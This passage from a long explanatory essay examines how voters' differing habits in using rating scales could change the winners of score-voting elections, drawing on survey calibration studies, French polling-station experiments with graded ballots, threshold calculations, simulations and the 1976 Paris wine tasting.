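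The habits were fairly stable. When 2,472 people answered the same questions again, typically seven weeks later, about 89% of the variation in the stretcher (how widely they spread their ratings) persisted, compared with 55% of the variation in the shifter (how generously they rated). The stretcher therefore looks more like a lasting trait.

But how people use a scale also depends partly on the topic. In a longer survey with 388 calibration questions on 60 topics, about three fifths of the variation in scale use was common to all topics. The share rose to about three quarters when the researchers dropped the visual questions and the vignettes about broad public matters such as corruption. The rest was specific to the topic, so how someone rates circles only partly predicts how they would rate candidates.

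The visual questions fit the first condition for calibration better than the vignettes do, though one person's screen may be brighter than another's. But they are a weak guide to how people rate their own lives. The spread of a person's visual ratings correlated at only 0.12 with the spread of their well-being ratings, compared with 0.46 for the vignettes. The vignettes may be a better guide because they resemble the well-being questions, or they may only seem better because people project their own lives into them, as Deaton suspected.

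Benjamin and colleagues tried to check for projection. In the main survey they had told respondents to imagine that everything the vignettes left out was as it was in their own lives. In the longer survey they dropped this instruction and asked about situations in other people's lives. The correlations with well-being were almost the same. The researchers took this to mean that people project whether or not anyone tells them to. That may be right, but the result doesn't show how much people project.

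A comparison with facts gives better reason to trust the method. Respondents stated their height in feet and inches and also rated it from 0 to 100. A standardised measure of the link between the two, which would be 1 if they agreed perfectly, was 0.49 for the raw ratings and 0.85 for the corrected ones. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. The calibration questions had nothing to do with height or weight, so this suggests that the way a person uses a scale carries over at least partly to quite different subjects.

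### Differences between groups in one country

Respondents' characteristics, such as age, income and education, together accounted for only 7% of the variation in the shifter and 14% in the stretcher. Scale use varied much more among people who shared these characteristics than between groups that differed in them.

Even so, some differences in the stretcher are relevant to elections. Holding other characteristics constant, the stretcher was about 0.13 higher for unemployed respondents than for employed ones, and about 0.06 lower for married respondents than for those who had never married. It was also about 0.04 lower for each step up a six-level scale of religious attendance, so someone who attends services more than once a week would have a stretcher about 0.2 lower than someone who never attends.

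Religious attendance is one of the clearest differences between American Republicans and Democrats. If this habit carried over to ballots, devout voters would leave narrower gaps between the candidates and Republicans would lose some influence. The difference between the parties would be much smaller than 0.2, since both have supporters at every level of attendance. Asian respondents had the same average stretcher as their comparison group once the researchers held other characteristics constant, but this result concerns only Asian Americans who work online and answer in English.

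Scale use was also linked to opinion in the well-being data. Benjamin and colleagues show that the covariance between people's stretchers and what they are rating biases a group's average rating, much like the term that can reverse a score election. They estimated that this covariance was negative for well-being, so the raw averages were mostly a little too low. But correcting for scale use had little effect on the link between life satisfaction and characteristics such as income and marriage. It had more effect for anxiety, because people's scale use varied more around the middle of the scale, where the anxiety ratings lay, than around 70, where the life satisfaction ratings lay.

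They also found that correction reduced the variation in people's reported well-being by more than half. About four fifths of that reduction came from removing random response errors and one fifth from removing differences in scale use.

### Reactions to the calibration method

Economists have welcomed this work but want more evidence. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research papers, published evaluations by Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati, who both study well-being, in *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025). Both gave the paper they reviewed 95 out of 100 overall.

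Kaiser doubted that a single question can satisfy both conditions for calibration, because people are more likely to see circles alike but more likely to rate vignettes the way they rate their own lives. He wanted to see the results compared with those of HOPIT and the study repeated in other countries and in more traditional surveys. He considered the small effect on the life satisfaction results the most important finding, because it suggests that scale use may distort well-being research less than people feared.

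Prati was more concerned about the cost of extra questions. The results rely on many calibration questions, and he was not sure how well the correction would work with the two or three that an ordinary survey could include. He suspected that this cost is one reason vignettes have not been widely used in 20 years. Election officials would find it even harder to ask voters to rate circles before they vote.

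In November 2025, the researchers were preparing a revised version that would add data from the Understanding America Study, a large representative panel. In their reply, they highlighted the question of how few calibration questions would be enough. Representative data would help show whether the habits of online workers are typical of Americans, but not how Americans differ from Japanese or Mexicans.

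### How evenly people space the numbers

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Caspar Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur found that people use scales almost linearly, and that how far they depart from this has little to do with who they are. This seems at first to be evidence against group differences in how people use scales, but their main experiment measured something else.

In April 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur had 578 people in the United States and 549 in the United Kingdom rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The respondents then saw a line with a marker for each number, and placed the markers so that the distances between them matched what they had meant by the numbers. Someone who thought the step from 3 to 4 was larger than the step from 7 to 8 could leave more space between the markers for 3 and 4. The markers started in random positions, so that nobody could get an evenly spaced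 scale by doing nothing.

The researchers scored how uneven the spacing was, from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (a single step covers the whole distance). The average was 0.17 and was almost the same in the two countries. About 36% of the respondents said they had wanted equal spacing. Other methods, such as comparing people's ratings of their own height with their actual height, mostly gave averages between 0.12 and 0.17.

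Personal characteristics explained less than 6% of the variation in these scores. People with more education and people who identified as white spaced the numbers slightly more evenly. Other characteristics made little difference.

The markers for 0 and 10 could not move, so the experiment could not detect whether people shift or stretch the scale. Someone who gives every candidate a 4, 5 or 6 might still regard the steps from 0 to 10 as equal, and would then get a perfect score in the experiment. Kaiser and Lepinteur's finding is therefore compatible with the large differences in stretch that Benjamin and his co-authors estimated. Kaiser and Lepinteur suggest that future work could combine their approach with measures of stretching and compression.

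The experiment gives some reassurance that a shared curve in scale use would rarely be steep. But both countries are rich and mostly English-speaking, and the respondents described their own use of the scale. We can't tell from this experiment whether people in Japan or Argentina would space the numbers as evenly.

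## Ratings of candidates and experiments with scored ballots

The people in those studies rated circles, music and imaginary students. They may rate politicians differently, because people often have strong feelings about politicians and a vote has consequences. Some survey researchers have had people rate politicians, and a group of French economists has handed out scored ballots at polling stations on election day.

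### The same politicians on different numbers

Germans rated their own success in life more highly on a scale from −5 to +5 than on one from 0 to 10. Schwarz and Hippler (1994), in *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales*, found the same pattern in ratings of politicians. In late 1991 they asked 412 adults from the telephone directories of Mannheim and Heidelberg to rate six politicians, including Chancellor Helmut Kohl, on an imaginary thermometer. The top meant that the respondent thought very highly of the politician, and the bottom meant not very highly.

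After the researchers converted all the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating was 5.6 for people who had seen the numbers −5 to +5 and 4.9 for people who had seen 0 to 10. Of those who saw the negative numbers, 29% had an average rating below the midpoint, compared with 40% of those who did not. Whether people answered by mail or by telephone made no difference.

Schwarz and Hippler argue that "don't think very highly" suggests a lack of admiration next to a 0 but active dislike next to a −5, so fewer people give ratings that low.

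All six politicians were rated higher when the scale included negative numbers. Equal gains would not matter in a score election, but the largest gain was 1.3 points and the average was about 0.7, so the numbers on the scale also changed the gaps between politicians.

The day before the British general election of 1997, Haddock and Carrick (*How to make a politician more likeable and effective*, 1999) had people rate how caring, friendly, honest and intelligent Tony Blair was. The ratings were more favorable on a scale from −5 to +5 than on one from 0 to 10. In a second study, less than a week after he won, people who had rated him on the −5 to +5 scale also expected him to be a more effective prime minister.

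The effect is common but not universal. In *Evaluating Numeric Rating Scales*, Sangster and Willits examined 31 experiments from eight surveys and found that people were generally less likely to choose zero or a negative number than the equivalent point on a scale without negative numbers. But *The Effects of Numerical Labels on Response Scales* describes an earlier test in which changing the numbers made almost no difference, while changing the words at the bottom of the scale from "not given any more power" to "given much less power" had a larger effect.

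These experiments compared different scales rather than different groups of voters. An election would normally use one scale for everybody, so a label that makes all voters more generous would not by itself favour any community. It could if some groups avoid negative numbers more than others, but experiments of this kind cannot show whether they do.

### French polling stations in 2012

French researchers have tested new ballots at polling stations since the 2002 presidential election, when 5,000 voters tried approval voting, according to Baujard (2010) in *Framed Field Experiments*. Voters cast their official vote and then fill in an experimental ballot that has no effect on the result.

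During the first round of the French presidential election in April 2012, Baujard and colleagues invited all 4,319 people who voted at five polling stations to join an experiment, and 2,340 took part. Participants filled in an approval ballot for the ten candidates and then graded them on a scale that varied by place. The scale was 0, 1 and 2 in the city of Saint-Étienne, −1, 0 and 1 in the small town of Louvigny, and 0 to 20 in Strasbourg.

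The places had different politics, and conservative voters were less willing to take part. The researchers therefore weighted the ballots of the 1,294 people who gave a usable answer about their official vote, so that those official votes matched the national result. The table shows where six of the candidates finished after the weighting.

| | Approval | 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 | 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
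| François Hollande (Socialist) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| François Bayrou (centrist) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nicolas Sarkozy (president at the time) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon (left) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Marine Le Pen (far right) | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Eva Joly (Green) | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Hollande, who also won the real election, came first on every scale. The order of the lower-ranked candidates depended on the scale, especially when it included a negative grade.

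The average grade was 0.56 in Saint-Étienne, where the scale was 0, 1 and 2. In Louvigny, where it was −1, 0 and 1, the average was 0.82 after adding 1 to each grade to align the scales. The two averages should have matched if voters treated these as the same scale. Part of the difference comes from blanks, which counted as the lowest grade in Saint-Étienne but the middle one in Louvigny. The researchers could not separate blanks from deliberate zeros.

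To get around this, they looked only at the candidates each voter had approved, since a voter presumably grades anyone she approves. In Louvigny, 73% of voters gave the top grade to everyone they approved. In Saint-Étienne, 53% gave the middle grade to at least one candidate they approved. Voters seem to have felt that supporting someone required a positive number, and the top grade is the only positive number on the Louvigny scale.

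The negative grade did not raise all candidates' averages equally. Le Pen averaged 0.67 in Saint-Étienne and 0.66 in Louvigny, while Jacques Cheminade, whom few voters knew, averaged 0.12 and 0.51. Le Pen fell from fifth to eighth because three minor candidates overtook her. She received the top grade more often than any of them, but she also received many more −1s.

Baujard and colleagues checked whether they could restore the Saint-Étienne order by making the top grade in Louvigny worth more than 1. The grade would have to be worth at least 7.5 for Le Pen to pass all the minor candidates, and Bayrou would then drop from second to fourth. So the difference between the two ballots was more complicated than the same shift or stretch for every candidate.

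Le Pen's fall is less certain than the general pattern. Few of her voters took part in Louvigny, so the researchers counted each of them as 3.6 voters, compared with 1.2 in Saint-Étienne. Each place tested only one scale, so any relevant difference between the places that the weighting did not remove could also have affected the result.

The length of the scale had little effect. In Strasbourg, 60% of the grades were from 0 to 6, 23% from 7 to 13 and 17% from 14 to 20. In Saint-Étienne, 61% of the grades were 0, 22% were 1 and 17% were 2. Only Sarkozy and Joly had significantly different results on the two scales at the 5% level, and neither did at the 1% level.

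Sarkozy received the top grade from 34% of voters in Saint-Étienne, but only 27% in Strasbourg gave him a grade in the top band. French pupils often need 10 out of 20 to pass, and the researchers suggest that this school habit led voters who were tired of Sarkozy but still supported him to give him a mark just above 10. Two thirds of the grades in Strasbourg were round numbers (0, 5, 10, 15 or 20).

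A short scale hides some distinctions between candidates. On the two three-grade scales, almost a third of the consistent ballots gave the same grade to a candidate the voter approved and one the voter did not. On the 0 to 20 scale, this fell to 9%. *Some annoying grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Lebon and Igersheim, 2019) illustrates this with a ballot from Saint-Étienne on which only the approval mark separated Bayrou from others with the same grade.

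### The follow-up in 2017

Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, corrected the main weaknesses of this design in an experiment during the 2017 presidential election. They assigned the scales at random within each place, so that similar voters used different ballots, and they counted a blank as the lowest grade on every scale. The ballots stated this rule, and volunteers reminded voters of it. More than half of the voters at four polling stations took part, producing 1,016 ballots in Strasbourg and 661 in Hérouville-Saint-Clair, Normandy.

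Voters in Strasbourg tested scales that included negative grades. The table shows the average grades of six of the eleven candidates, with 1 added to every grade on the scales that start at −1.

| | 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 | 0 to 3 | −1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.57 | 1.79 |
| Benoît Hamon | 1.09 | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.74 |
| Emmanuel Macron | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
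| François Fillon | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Marine Le Pen | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Jacques Cheminade | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

Negative grades still raised many of the scores, so blanks did not fully explain the 2012 results. All six minor candidates scored higher with negative grades in both pairs of scales, and all but one of these gains were statistically significant. The scores of Le Pen and Fillon did not change significantly at the 5% level. Voters who did not approve of Le Pen or Fillon almost always gave them the lowest grade, whatever number it had, but many were reluctant to give a −1 to a minor candidate they knew little about.

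Among the Strasbourg volunteers, Mélenchon came first on the scale of 0, 1 and 2, and Hamon came first on the scale of −1, 0 and 1. The volunteers were not representative of France, and with about 250 ballots for each scale, chance may explain part of the difference. Mélenchon came first on both four-grade scales.

The Hérouville experiment tested the effect of scale length by having voters score candidates from either 0 to 3 or 0 to 5. On their approval ballots, voters approved 23% of the candidates on average. They put 22% in the upper half of the 0 to 3 scale and 23% in the upper half of the 0 to 5 scale. The candidates whose results did vary with length were mostly little known, and they did slightly better on longer scales. François Asselineau's average, as a share of the maximum, was 5% with approval, 6% with 0 to 3 and 9% with 0 to 5.

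### How much of the scale voters use

These averages are a poor measure of stretch, which gives a ballot its weight. The closest measure in the French experiments is whether a voter used both ends of the scale. In Hérouville, 84% of voters did so on the scale from 0 to 3, but only 65% did on the scale from 0 to 5. Almost everyone gave at least one candidate a 0, so nearly all the voters who didn't use both ends gave no candidate the top grade.

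The share must have been much lower on the 0 to 20 scale in 2012, where only 2.9% of the grades were 20s. With ten candidates on each ballot, that is about 0.3 per voter, so at most 29% of voters can have given anyone a 20. In Smith's 2004 exit poll, which used a 0 to 100 scale, only a minority used the full range too. The candidates and voters differed between these tests, but fewer people seem to give the top grade on longer scales.

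Voters use the bottom of the scale much more. In Strasbourg in 2012, 42% of the grades were 0, including blanks. Smith writes that 0 was the most common score in every poll he knew of that closely imitated an election with numerical scores, even when the scale had negative grades.

Instructions may change which score people give most often. From 1998 to 2000, University of Iowa pollsters asked people in several states to rate politicians on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from 0 to 100 on which higher numbers mean warmer feelings. They told people that 50 was neutral, and 50 was the most common answer. Smith's exit poll used the same range without mentioning 50, and the most common answer was 0. However, the Iowa pollsters asked only about well-known politicians and let people say when they did not recognise a name, which could also explain the difference.

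If nearly all voters give at least one candidate a 0, they differ in how much of the scale they use mainly because some give their favourite a 5 and others stop at 3 or 4. A voter with a habit of moderation would probably show it by not giving a 5.

Baujard and colleagues think many voters withhold the top grade because they do not believe any candidate deserves it, and that these voters care more about expressing an opinion than influencing the result. Sylvain Spinelli, who heads a French association that promotes scored ballots, sees this as a legitimate choice, a way of "abstaining just a bit", but concedes that voters may confuse voting with marking schoolwork.

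How often voters used the grades between the lowest and the highest also depended on the candidate. The next table shows the share of Hérouville voters who gave each major candidate one of these grades.

| | Approved the candidate, 0 to 3 | Approved the candidate, 0 to 5 | Did not approve, 0 to 3 | Did not approve, 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macron | 44% | 73% | 40% | 45% |
| Mélenchon | 36% | 66% | 33% | 44% |
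| Hamon | 52% | 63% | 36% | 45% |
| Fillon | 40% | 58% | 9% | 16% |
| Le Pen | 46% | 59% | 7% | 7% |

On the longer scale, Macron received the top grade from a smaller share of the voters who approved him than Le Pen or Fillon did. If this difference came from habits in using the scale, it would distort the candidates' totals. But Macron's supporters may have felt less strongly, or they may have approved several candidates and saved the top grade for someone else. The shorter scale shows no such pattern, and only about 40 voters in each group approved Le Pen. The results therefore give no clear sign that the camps used the scale differently, though a small difference could easily have gone undetected.

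### Voting for maximum effect

A voter who only wants to influence the result has no reason to use the middle grades. If the voter who scored Ito 10, Lund 6 and Mora 7 expects a close race between Lund and Mora, each extra point for Mora helps her side, so she has no reason to stop before 10. For the same reason, she lowers Lund to 0. Her ballot then moves the margin between them by 10 points instead of 1.

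If every voter did this, differences in stretch would disappear. If only some voters did it, the differences would shrink among those voters but could grow between them and everyone else. It would then matter whether the two groups supported the same candidates.

Few of the French voters used only the lowest and highest grades. In Hérouville, 11.7% did so on the scale from 0 to 3, and 4.5% on the scale from 0 to 5. When Baujard and colleagues counted only the grades for the five major candidates, where strategy matters most, the shares were 18% and 8.7%. Some of these voters probably saw the candidates as either good or bad and were not being strategic.

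The researchers asked people to treat the experimental ballots as real votes, but the ballots did not count, so marking them cautiously could not make a candidate lose the presidency. Baujard and colleagues expect that if a country adopted a scored ballot, the media and political parties would explain how the scores work and more people would vote strategically. That seems right, although parties might not reach all communities equally well, and those they missed would be the most likely to keep their old scoring habits.

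People do not always vote strategically when the stakes are real. Baujard and Lebon, in *Not-so-strategic voters*, estimated that fewer than 7% of votes in the first round of the 2017 election were insincere votes cast for strategic reasons. Voters who had to choose between expressing their views and influencing the outcome were twice as likely to express their views. These figures are for the official ballot, where voting strategically may mean abandoning a favourite. More people might vote strategically on a scored ballot, where they only have to raise their favourite from a 4 to a 5.

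Scored ballots also differ from surveys because voters see all the candidates at once. Respondents to the Iowa telephone polls heard one name at a time and gave almost only round numbers. Voters in Smith's exit poll saw the full list and were more willing to write scores such as 64, 72 and 73. Smith thinks they were making finer comparisons. Comparing candidates may also encourage voters to give the best one the top score and the worst one the bottom score, whatever their usual rating habits, but the Hérouville results suggest that many still don't use the full scale.

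Laboratory tests might understate how differently people use rating scales in elections. *Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2016) compared the 2012 polling stations with a laboratory experiment in which participants preferred some options to others because of money, not politics. People used the different scales in similar ways in the laboratory but not at the polling stations. The paper suggests that people may interpret the scales differently, especially negative grades, when they are grading real candidates.

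### Comparing groups of voters

None of these experiments compared cultural groups using the same scored ballot. The French researchers varied the ballot, and in 2012 they had no usable information about participants' social backgrounds, even for weighting. Their results show that French voters differ in how much of a scale they use, but not whether these differences follow ethnic or national lines.

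Alós-Ferrer and Granić (2009), in *Approval Voting in Germany*, tested approval ballots at the 2008 state election in Hesse and found that four parties, rather than two, would have been of roughly similar size. They later reported a second test at a federal election. Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues (2014), in *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?*, mention a similar approval experiment in Benin. Darmann, Grundner and Klamler used an exit poll at the 2015 state election in Styria, Austria, to classify the parties as popular, polarising, medium or unpopular.

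Comparing these results is unlikely to reveal much about rating habits. The French participants approved an average of 2.58 of the ten candidates in 2012. If voters in another country approved an average of four, they might be more generous, or they might have better candidates. Approval ballots also have only two grades, so they cannot show how widely a voter would spread her scores on a longer scale.

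Surveys that ask how much people like parties or politicians have the same problem. The Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, a collaboration between national election surveys, has people in many countries rate their parties from 0 (strongly dislike) to 10 (strongly like). This is close to a score ballot, except that the ratings don't decide an election. Researchers could calculate the standard deviation of each person's ratings and average it by country, but people rate their own country's parties, so a wide spread may reflect parties that are far apart or bitter politics rather than how people use the scale.

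Feeling thermometers allow a better comparison within one country, where all groups rate the same politicians. Cerda and Basar's results on other subjects might lead us to expect Hispanic Americans to leave wider gaps between politicians than other Americans do. Stronger political feeling could also cause such gaps. Researchers could partly allow for this by comparing people who support the same party equally strongly. They could also check whether the same people leave wider gaps when they rate things unrelated to politics. A difference that appeared in both comparisons would be fairly good evidence of a habit in how people use the scale.

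Some people do seem to give extreme answers to political questions consistently. Rosema and Louwerse (2016), in *Response Scales in Voting Advice Applications*, studied a Dutch website that recommends parties to voters. Before the 2014 local elections, users rated policies by moving a slider between two labelled ends, and the software recorded each position as a number from 0 to 100. When the researchers converted these numbers to shorter scales, many users would have received different recommendations, but those with an extreme response style would not, because answers at the ends stay at the ends on any scale. The users rated policies, not candidates, and some of them may have had extreme opinions instead of an extreme response style.

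Experiments that pay participants could separate differences in how people use rating scales from differences in what they prefer. If researchers in several countries paid participants the same amounts for the same winning options, everyone would have nearly the same reasons to prefer one option to another. Any consistent difference between countries in how widely people spread their scores would then come from habit, strategy or how much the money mattered to them. The experiments would probably underestimate the difference in ratings of politicians, since the French participants used the scales more alike in the laboratory than when they graded politicians.

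## How large a difference would change a winner

Even without scored ballots from different cultural groups, we can calculate how large a difference in scale use would have to be to change a result. Suppose a group makes up a share *p* of the voters and, for the same feelings, writes gaps *r* times as wide as everyone else's. Its effective share of the vote is

*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

A group with 55% of the voters and *r* = 0.9 has a weight of 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495, against 0.45 for everyone else, so its share of the total weight is 0.495/0.945, or 52.4%. At *r* = 0.8 its share is 49.4%. If the whole group supports X and everyone else supports Y equally strongly, X loses when the group's share of the total weight is below half. This happens when *r* is less than (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the group's share of the voters.

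| Share of the voters | Effective share at *r* = 0.9 | Effective share at *r* = 0.8 | X loses if *r* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 48.4% | 45.4% | 0.96 |
| 52% | 49.4% | 46.4% | 0.92 |
| 55% | 52.4% | 49.4% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 57.4% | 54.5% | 0.67 |

In principle, a majority of any size can lose a score election. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) gives an example in which B wins although 98 of the 99 voters prefer A. On a scale from 0 to 100, this can happen if the 98 each put A one point ahead and the last voter puts B 99 points ahead. But *r* would be about 0.01 in that case, and nobody has found two communities whose rating habits differ nearly that much.

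### Groups that split their votes

Few communities vote as a bloc. Let *q*₁ be the fraction of the group that favours X, and *q*₂ the fraction of everyone else. If all voters feel equally strongly, X leads when

*pr*(2*q*₁ − 1) + (1 − *p*)(2*q*₂ − 1) > 0

The term 2*q* − 1 is X's lead within a group. If 60% favour X and 40% favour Y, it is 0.2.

| Group's share of the voters | Group's support for X | Everyone else's support for X | X's support overall | X loses if *r* is below |
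|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 42% | 51% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 70% | 40% | 55% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 80% | 47% | 50.3% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 55% | 52% | 53.5% | Never |

A 51% majority that came entirely from one group would be lost at *r* = 0.96. In the top row X has the same 51%, but *r* has to fall to 0.80 before X loses its lead, because 40% of the group with the narrow gaps support Y and their votes count for less too. In the bottom row both groups lean towards X, so no difference in scale use can reverse the result.

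X's loss from the habit is *p* × (1 − *r*) × (2*q*₁ − 1), the group's size times the narrowing of its gaps times X's lead within it. In the third row, *r* is 0.85, so X loses 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.6, or 0.9 percentage points. X was only 0.6 points ahead, so Y wins. If the group had divided evenly between the candidates, X would have lost nothing from its habit. Scale use therefore matters most when groups with different habits support opposing candidates and the race is close.

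### Measured differences beside the thresholds

The best estimates of *r* between countries come from the students who rated imaginary people. The widest difference was between Hong Kong and Burkina Faso, where *r* was about 0.85. It was about 0.96 between Japan and the United States. If two such groups voted as opposing blocs, an *r* of 0.85 would be enough to reverse a result of up to about 54 to 46, and an *r* of 0.96 would be enough to reverse one of up to about 51 to 49. Neither would reverse the election in which the groups gave X 60% and 42%.

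These are differences between people who don't vote in the same elections. Within the United States, the online survey by Benjamin and colleagues found that the stretch fell by about 0.04 for each step up a six-level scale of religious attendance. If one party's supporters averaged one step higher than the other's, *r* would be about 0.96, roughly the threshold for changing the winner of a 51 to 49 race. The difference for unemployed people was larger, at 0.13, but it would matter less. If one voter in 20 is unemployed and these voters favour X by 60 to 40, their wider gaps between scores would add only about 0.13 percentage points to X's lead.

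Some differences may affect only part of the scale. In the slider experiment in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, highly educated respondents tended to put slightly smaller distances between the numbers at the lower end. If a step there stands for less feeling, these voters would score two candidates they disliked slightly further apart than other voters with the same feelings would, and so have slightly more influence on a contest between them. A small effect could still decide a 51 to 49 race, and according to the paper, other small effects may have gone undetected.

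The ratio *r* compares two groups' average distances from the midpoint, and comparing their counts of end-point answers instead can exaggerate the difference. For Hong Kong and Burkina Faso, the average distances give a ratio of 0.85, while the shares of ratings at the ends (leaving out the midpoint) give 0.69. The ratios differ because a student who avoids the end usually still chooses the point next to it, so her rating is closer to the midpoint but not at it.

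The same count can also go with different values of *r*. Suppose everyone gives the opponent a 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, while 65% of one group and 50% of another give their favourite a 5. If the rest of both groups give their favourite a 4, the average gaps are 4.65 and 4.5, and *r* is 0.97. If the rest give a 2 instead, the gaps are 3.95 and 3.5, and *r* is 0.89. An *r* of 0.97 would change almost no elections, but an *r* of 0.89 would reverse the result of a bloc election split 52 to 48.

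### Simulated elections

Supporters of score voting often rely on computer simulations. In the best-known set, from 2000, Smith simulated voters and gave each one a utility for every candidate, either at random or based on the voters' and candidates' positions on several issues. The voters voted under about 30 combinations of voting method and voter behaviour. Smith measured each combination by its Bayesian regret, the average total utility lost because the best candidate did not win.

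He tried 144 combinations of settings, with 5 to 200 voters and two to five candidates. Score voting had the lowest regret in all of them, whether the voters were honest or strategic. With 20 honest voters, five candidates and random utilities, its regret was 0.05, compared with 0.13 for the Borda count (which gives points by rank), 0.49 for voting for one candidate and 1.50 for picking a winner at random.

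These results cannot show what unequal scale use would do, because Smith's honest voters all use the scale in the same way. Each gives her favorite candidate +1 and her least favorite −1, and places the others between them in proportion to their utilities. With two candidates, every ballot reads +1 and −1, so score voting becomes a majority vote. In this simulation, a camp of 55 voters would therefore always beat a camp of 45, and score voting has the same regret as almost every other method, 0.14.

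Smith noted that scaled votes would always elect the best candidate if the distance between the best and worst candidates were the same for every voter. Otherwise, scaling loses some information about strength of feeling. This probably helps explain why the regret of honest score voting fell from 0.14 with two candidates to 0.05 with five. The distance between the best and worst of five random utilities varies less from voter to voter, relative to its average, than the distance between two.

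Later simulations make a similar assumption. Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023), in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, simulated 10,000 electorates with six candidates and clustered voter opinions. They scored each method from 0%, for a random winner, to 100%, for always electing the candidate with the highest total utility. STAR voting and a ranked method based on one-to-one contests did best. Wolk directs the Equal Vote Coalition, which campaigns for STAR. The simulated voters who ignored the polls rescaled their utilities to fill the 0 to 5 ballot, which again removed any habit of using only part of the scale.

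Wolk and colleagues let groups differ in strategy. They took the voters who preferred one candidate to another and changed these voters' ballots one at a time, starting with the voter who had the most to gain, until the result changed. This shows how much a group could gain by voting tactically, but it doesn't test the effect of a group unintentionally leaving narrow gaps between its scores.

*Electoral Systems Simulator* (2026) compares ten electoral systems in eight scenarios that differ in how voters are spread across an ideological space. This is useful for studying polarisation, but two voters with the same ideological position may still give different scores. Simulations that give each cultural group its own response style seem to be missing from the literature. They would be simple to run, for example by multiplying one group's score gaps by 0.85 before the count.

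The closest substitute is a model of one-sided strategy that Jameson Quinn proposed and Smith solved in a 2011 note on his website. Two candidates, called Gore and Bush, receive random honest scores between 0 and 1, adjusted so that more voters prefer Gore. Some of Bush's supporters then exaggerate to 1 for Bush and 0 for Gore, while Gore's supporters stay honest. If Gore's honest lead is *P*, Bush wins when the fraction of his supporters who exaggerate is greater than

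*P* / (1 − *P*)

In a 55 to 45 race *P* is 0.1, so Bush needs 11% of his supporters to exaggerate. In a 51 to 49 race he needs 2%. If Gore has more than three supporters for each of Bush's, Bush can't win even if all his supporters exaggerate.

This is the effective-share formula in another form. In the model, honest voters score the candidates an average of one third apart, and exaggerators score them 1 apart. When 11% of Bush's supporters exaggerate, their average gap is 1.22 times that of Gore's supporters. The *r* of Gore's camp is therefore 1/1.22, or 0.82, which is the threshold for a 55% bloc. The arithmetic is the same whether one camp exaggerates on purpose or the other scores cautiously out of habit.

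Smith's website also reports simulations in which one side had more strategic voters than the other. *Range voting with mixtures of honest and strategic voters (Executive Summary)* reports that score voting's regret rose but stayed below that of instant-runoff and Condorcet methods, which use ranked ballots, even in conditions designed to make the problem severe. This gives some reason to think that score voting would still beat these methods on average satisfaction if groups differed moderately in stretch. But regret is an average over many elections and all voters. If one community habitually leaves narrow gaps, its candidates would bear the losses every time, which a low average would not show.

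### The wine tasting in Paris

Individual habits matter much more in a small panel than in an electorate. If people's stretches vary as much as Benjamin and colleagues estimated, the average stretch of five randomly chosen people would typically differ from 1 by about 0.13, compared with about 0.01 for 1,000 people. Chance alone could easily produce an *r* of 0.8 between two halves of a panel.

In May 1976 the British wine merchant Steven Spurrier had nine French judges taste ten red wines blind, four from Bordeaux and six from California. The judges marked each wine out of 20, and Spurrier added up the marks. According to the wine site Bevinars, a Californian wine, Stag's Leap, won with 127.5 points, ahead of the Bordeaux wines Mouton-Rothschild (126), Haut-Brion (125.5) and Montrose (122).

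One judge, Christian Vannequé, gave marks from 3 to 17 (standard deviation 5.1), while another, Pierre Tari, gave marks from 11 to 17 (standard deviation 1.7). A judge who uses a wide range has more influence on the totals, which *Wine stars and bars* (2025) calls the range effect.

The judges' individual marks are public, so anyone can recount them. Spurrier and his colleague Patricia Gallagher also marked the wines, but their marks did not count towards the official result. The table shows the outcome with and without their marks. In the standardised rows, each mark is its distance from the judge's average divided by that judge's standard deviation. In the rank rows, each wine's number is the sum of its places on the judges' lists, so the lowest number wins.

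| | Stag's Leap | Mouton-Rothschild | Haut-Brion | Montrose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges, marks | **127.5** | 126 | 125.5 | 122 |
| Nine judges, standardised | **5.8** | 5.7 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Nine judges, ranks | 32.5 | 36.5 | **30** | 32.5 |
| All eleven, marks | **155.5** | 155 | 145.5 | 150 |
| All eleven, standardised | 6.7 | **7.0** | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| All eleven, ranks | **40.5** | 42 | 49 | **40.5** |

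After standardising, Stag's Leap still wins narrowly among the nine official judges, but Mouton-Rothschild wins when all eleven are counted. Michel Dovaz, whose marks were close together, put Mouton-Rothschild 5 points above Stag's Leap, a gap of 2.5 of his standard deviations. Odette Kahn, whose marks ran from 2 to 15, put Stag's Leap 3 points above Mouton-Rothschild, a gap of only 0.6 of hers. Converting the nine judges' marks to ranks makes Haut-Brion the winner.

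None of these recounts is clearly the right one. *Wine stars and bars* points out that a judge's wide range may reflect strong opinions, which ranks ignore. It may also reflect tactics. Before the judges tasted the reds, Spurrier announced that a Californian wine had won the tasting of the whites. According to Bevinars, Spurrier later recalled thinking that the judges had become determined to pick a French red. Kahn, who later demanded her ballot back, gave two of the Californian reds a 2.

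The nine official judges were all French wine experts, so these differences in spread were between individuals, not countries. They were also far larger than any average difference researchers have measured between countries. The result changed easily because the top three wines were within 2 points of each other. Differences in spread could also change the result of a close election between two communities.

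## Ballots and counting rules meant to reduce the problem

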